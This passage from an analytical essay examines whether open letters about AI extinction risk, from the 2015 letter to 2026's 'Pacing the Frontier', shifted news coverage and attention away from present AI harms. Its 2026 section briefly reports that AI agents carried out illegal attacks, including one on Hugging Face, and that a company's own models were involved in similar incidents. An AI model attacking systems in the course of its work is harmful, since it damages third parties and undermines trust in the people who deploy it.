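The search analysis is the most elaborate. It used data from January 2022 and adjusted for general interest in AI, which makes people search for both extinction and bias. Without that adjustment, the two can rise together even if one takes attention from the other. Most of the estimated effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would move a week from the median to about the 62nd percentile.

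The analysis treated copyright as the only possible exception among present harms, but searches for "AI ethics" also fell slightly, by 0.1 standard deviations, with a margin of error that excluded zero. The copyright result also shows that the model is fragile. The estimated effect on copyright searches was negative, yet those searches rose by 1.3 standard deviations after the surge of interest in existential risk, more than searches for any other topic. Lawsuits over the use of books and pictures to train AI could have caused that rise, as could copyright disputes unrelated to AI. The model assumes that no such outside cause affects both kinds of search, which the writer admitted was unrealistic.

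The grants are more encouraging for people who work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. But even a large increase can't rule out that the group would have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

None of the five kinds of evidence measures newspaper coverage. Two other sets of results come closer to doing so. In Swedish opinion pages, articles about short-term risks increased more than articles about long-term ones. In Ryazanov and colleagues' results, specific dangers such as fraud accounted for much of the increase in sentences that treat AI as a danger. Both suggest that present harms got more attention in 2023, at the same time as extinction did, although they too lack a counterfactual.

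Researchers outside the dispute also took up the question. Hertie School, a university in Berlin, reports that Fabrizio Gilardi and four colleagues warned in October 2024 that dominant stories about AI can skew policy and research at the expense of less publicised concerns, and asked for evidence. In April 2025, Hoes and Gilardi published experiments in which headlines about extinction did not make readers care less about immediate harms. The experiments did not test whether editors, who have limited pages and reporters, cover those harms less when extinction is in the news. A researcher could test this by counting articles about biased AI in a fixed list of newspapers for each week of 2023 and checking whether they became rarer in the weeks when extinction was in the headlines.

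### October 2025: the superintelligence statement

The superintelligence statement asked for much more than the Pause letter did, because its proposed ban had no end date. According to FLI's website, the statement has 134,015 signatures, more than ten times as many as the 2015 letter.

The statement didn't necessarily get ten times the coverage, because signatures accumulate for years, while reporters mostly write about a letter when it is new. The Pause letter was already a major story when it had just over 1,000 names. Some people also sign because they read about a letter in the news, so a large total may be an effect of coverage.

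The main rival cause is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI that came out in September 2025, a month before the statement. Reviews, extracts and interviews usually continue for weeks after a book comes out, so reporters were probably still writing about it when the statement appeared. Shen's series covers both events but gives only one figure for the whole year, and no other study of news coverage seems to reach October 2025.

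Separating the effects of the book and the statement would be easier than separating those of GPT-4 and the Pause letter, because the book has a distinctive title. A researcher could sort that autumn's articles about superintelligence into those that mention only the book, only the statement, both or neither. A large "neither" group that was already growing in August would suggest that something else mattered more than either. Until someone does this, researchers can attribute to the statement only the articles about it.

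### 2026: letters in the middle of events

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in which employees of AI companies asked for an option to slow development, appeared on 28 July 2026. The attack on Hugging Face was already public, and Anthropic disclosed shortly afterwards that its own models had been involved in similar incidents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay about the pace of AI development on 12 September, soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from the company with a warning about extinction.

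An interrupted time series could show very little about how *Pacing the Frontier* affected coverage. News about Hugging Face filled the days before the letter, so those days can't serve as a baseline for normal coverage. The letter's effect is also hard to separate from that of the Anthropic news that filled the days afterward. The Hugging Face attack may also have persuaded some employees to sign, in which case it caused both the letter and much of the coverage around it.

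Coverage that September suggests that incidents had become more persuasive than letters. The *Spiegel* columnist who stopped dismissing the warnings as publicity said he did so because of illegal attacks by AI agents. The *Wall Street Journal* also used the Hugging Face attack to explain why the danger was serious. In 2015 reporters had no such incident to write about, so they needed a letter, a film or a celebrity's remark to prompt a story. By 2026 they could report something AI systems had done and ask letter signatories for comment.

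This reading is plausible, but it rests on only a few articles. The distinction between letters and events is also not always clear. Coxon's resignation was an event, but it made news because of the warning that came with it, much as an open letter does. The incidents became public partly because companies disclosed them, and companies have some choice over when to do that.

A better test would compare letters published in quiet weeks with letters published just after an incident. FLI's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, for example, is dated 24 March 2026, months before the attack on Hugging Face. If it received far less coverage than *Pacing the Frontier*, events may explain the difference, although the two letters also differed in their signatories and demands.

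### Which letters made news, for how long, and what changed

The letters that became famous differed widely in length and in what they asked for. The extinction statement had 22 words, while the 2015 letter came with a 12-page attachment. One letter asked for research and others for a ban. But all of them had well-known signatories, and most appeared when AI was already in the news.

Letters that failed to make news may have had the same advantages, so these may not guarantee coverage. FLI's website also lists an October 2023 letter, written with the youth group Encode Justice, that asked for three American laws covering both present and future harms. A February 2024 letter from FLI and The Elders, a group of former world leaders, called for action on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. Nobody seems to have studied how newspapers covered either letter. If they got little attention,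 famous names are not enough, and a letter may also need a simpler message or better timing.

There is hardly any evidence on how long the attention lasted. The best evidence is indirect and comes from the analysis of Google searches in 2023. Search interest in existential risk rose sharply that spring but had fallen back towards its earlier level by the autumn, which looks more like a brief spike than a lasting increase. But people stop searching for a subject once they know about it, and news articles still mentioned the Pause letter six months later, so news coverage may have faded more slowly.

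There is better evidence that the letters changed the volume of coverage than that they changed its framing. A widely reported letter adds at least some articles in the week it appears. The weapons letter probably also shifted that summer's stories towards autonomous weapons. In 2023, mentions of artificial general intelligence grew only as fast as other AI news, and in Sweden the debate moved mainly towards short-term risks. The Pause letter did present one remedy, a halt to training, to a large audience, but no study has yet counted how often reporters mentioned it before and after March 2023.
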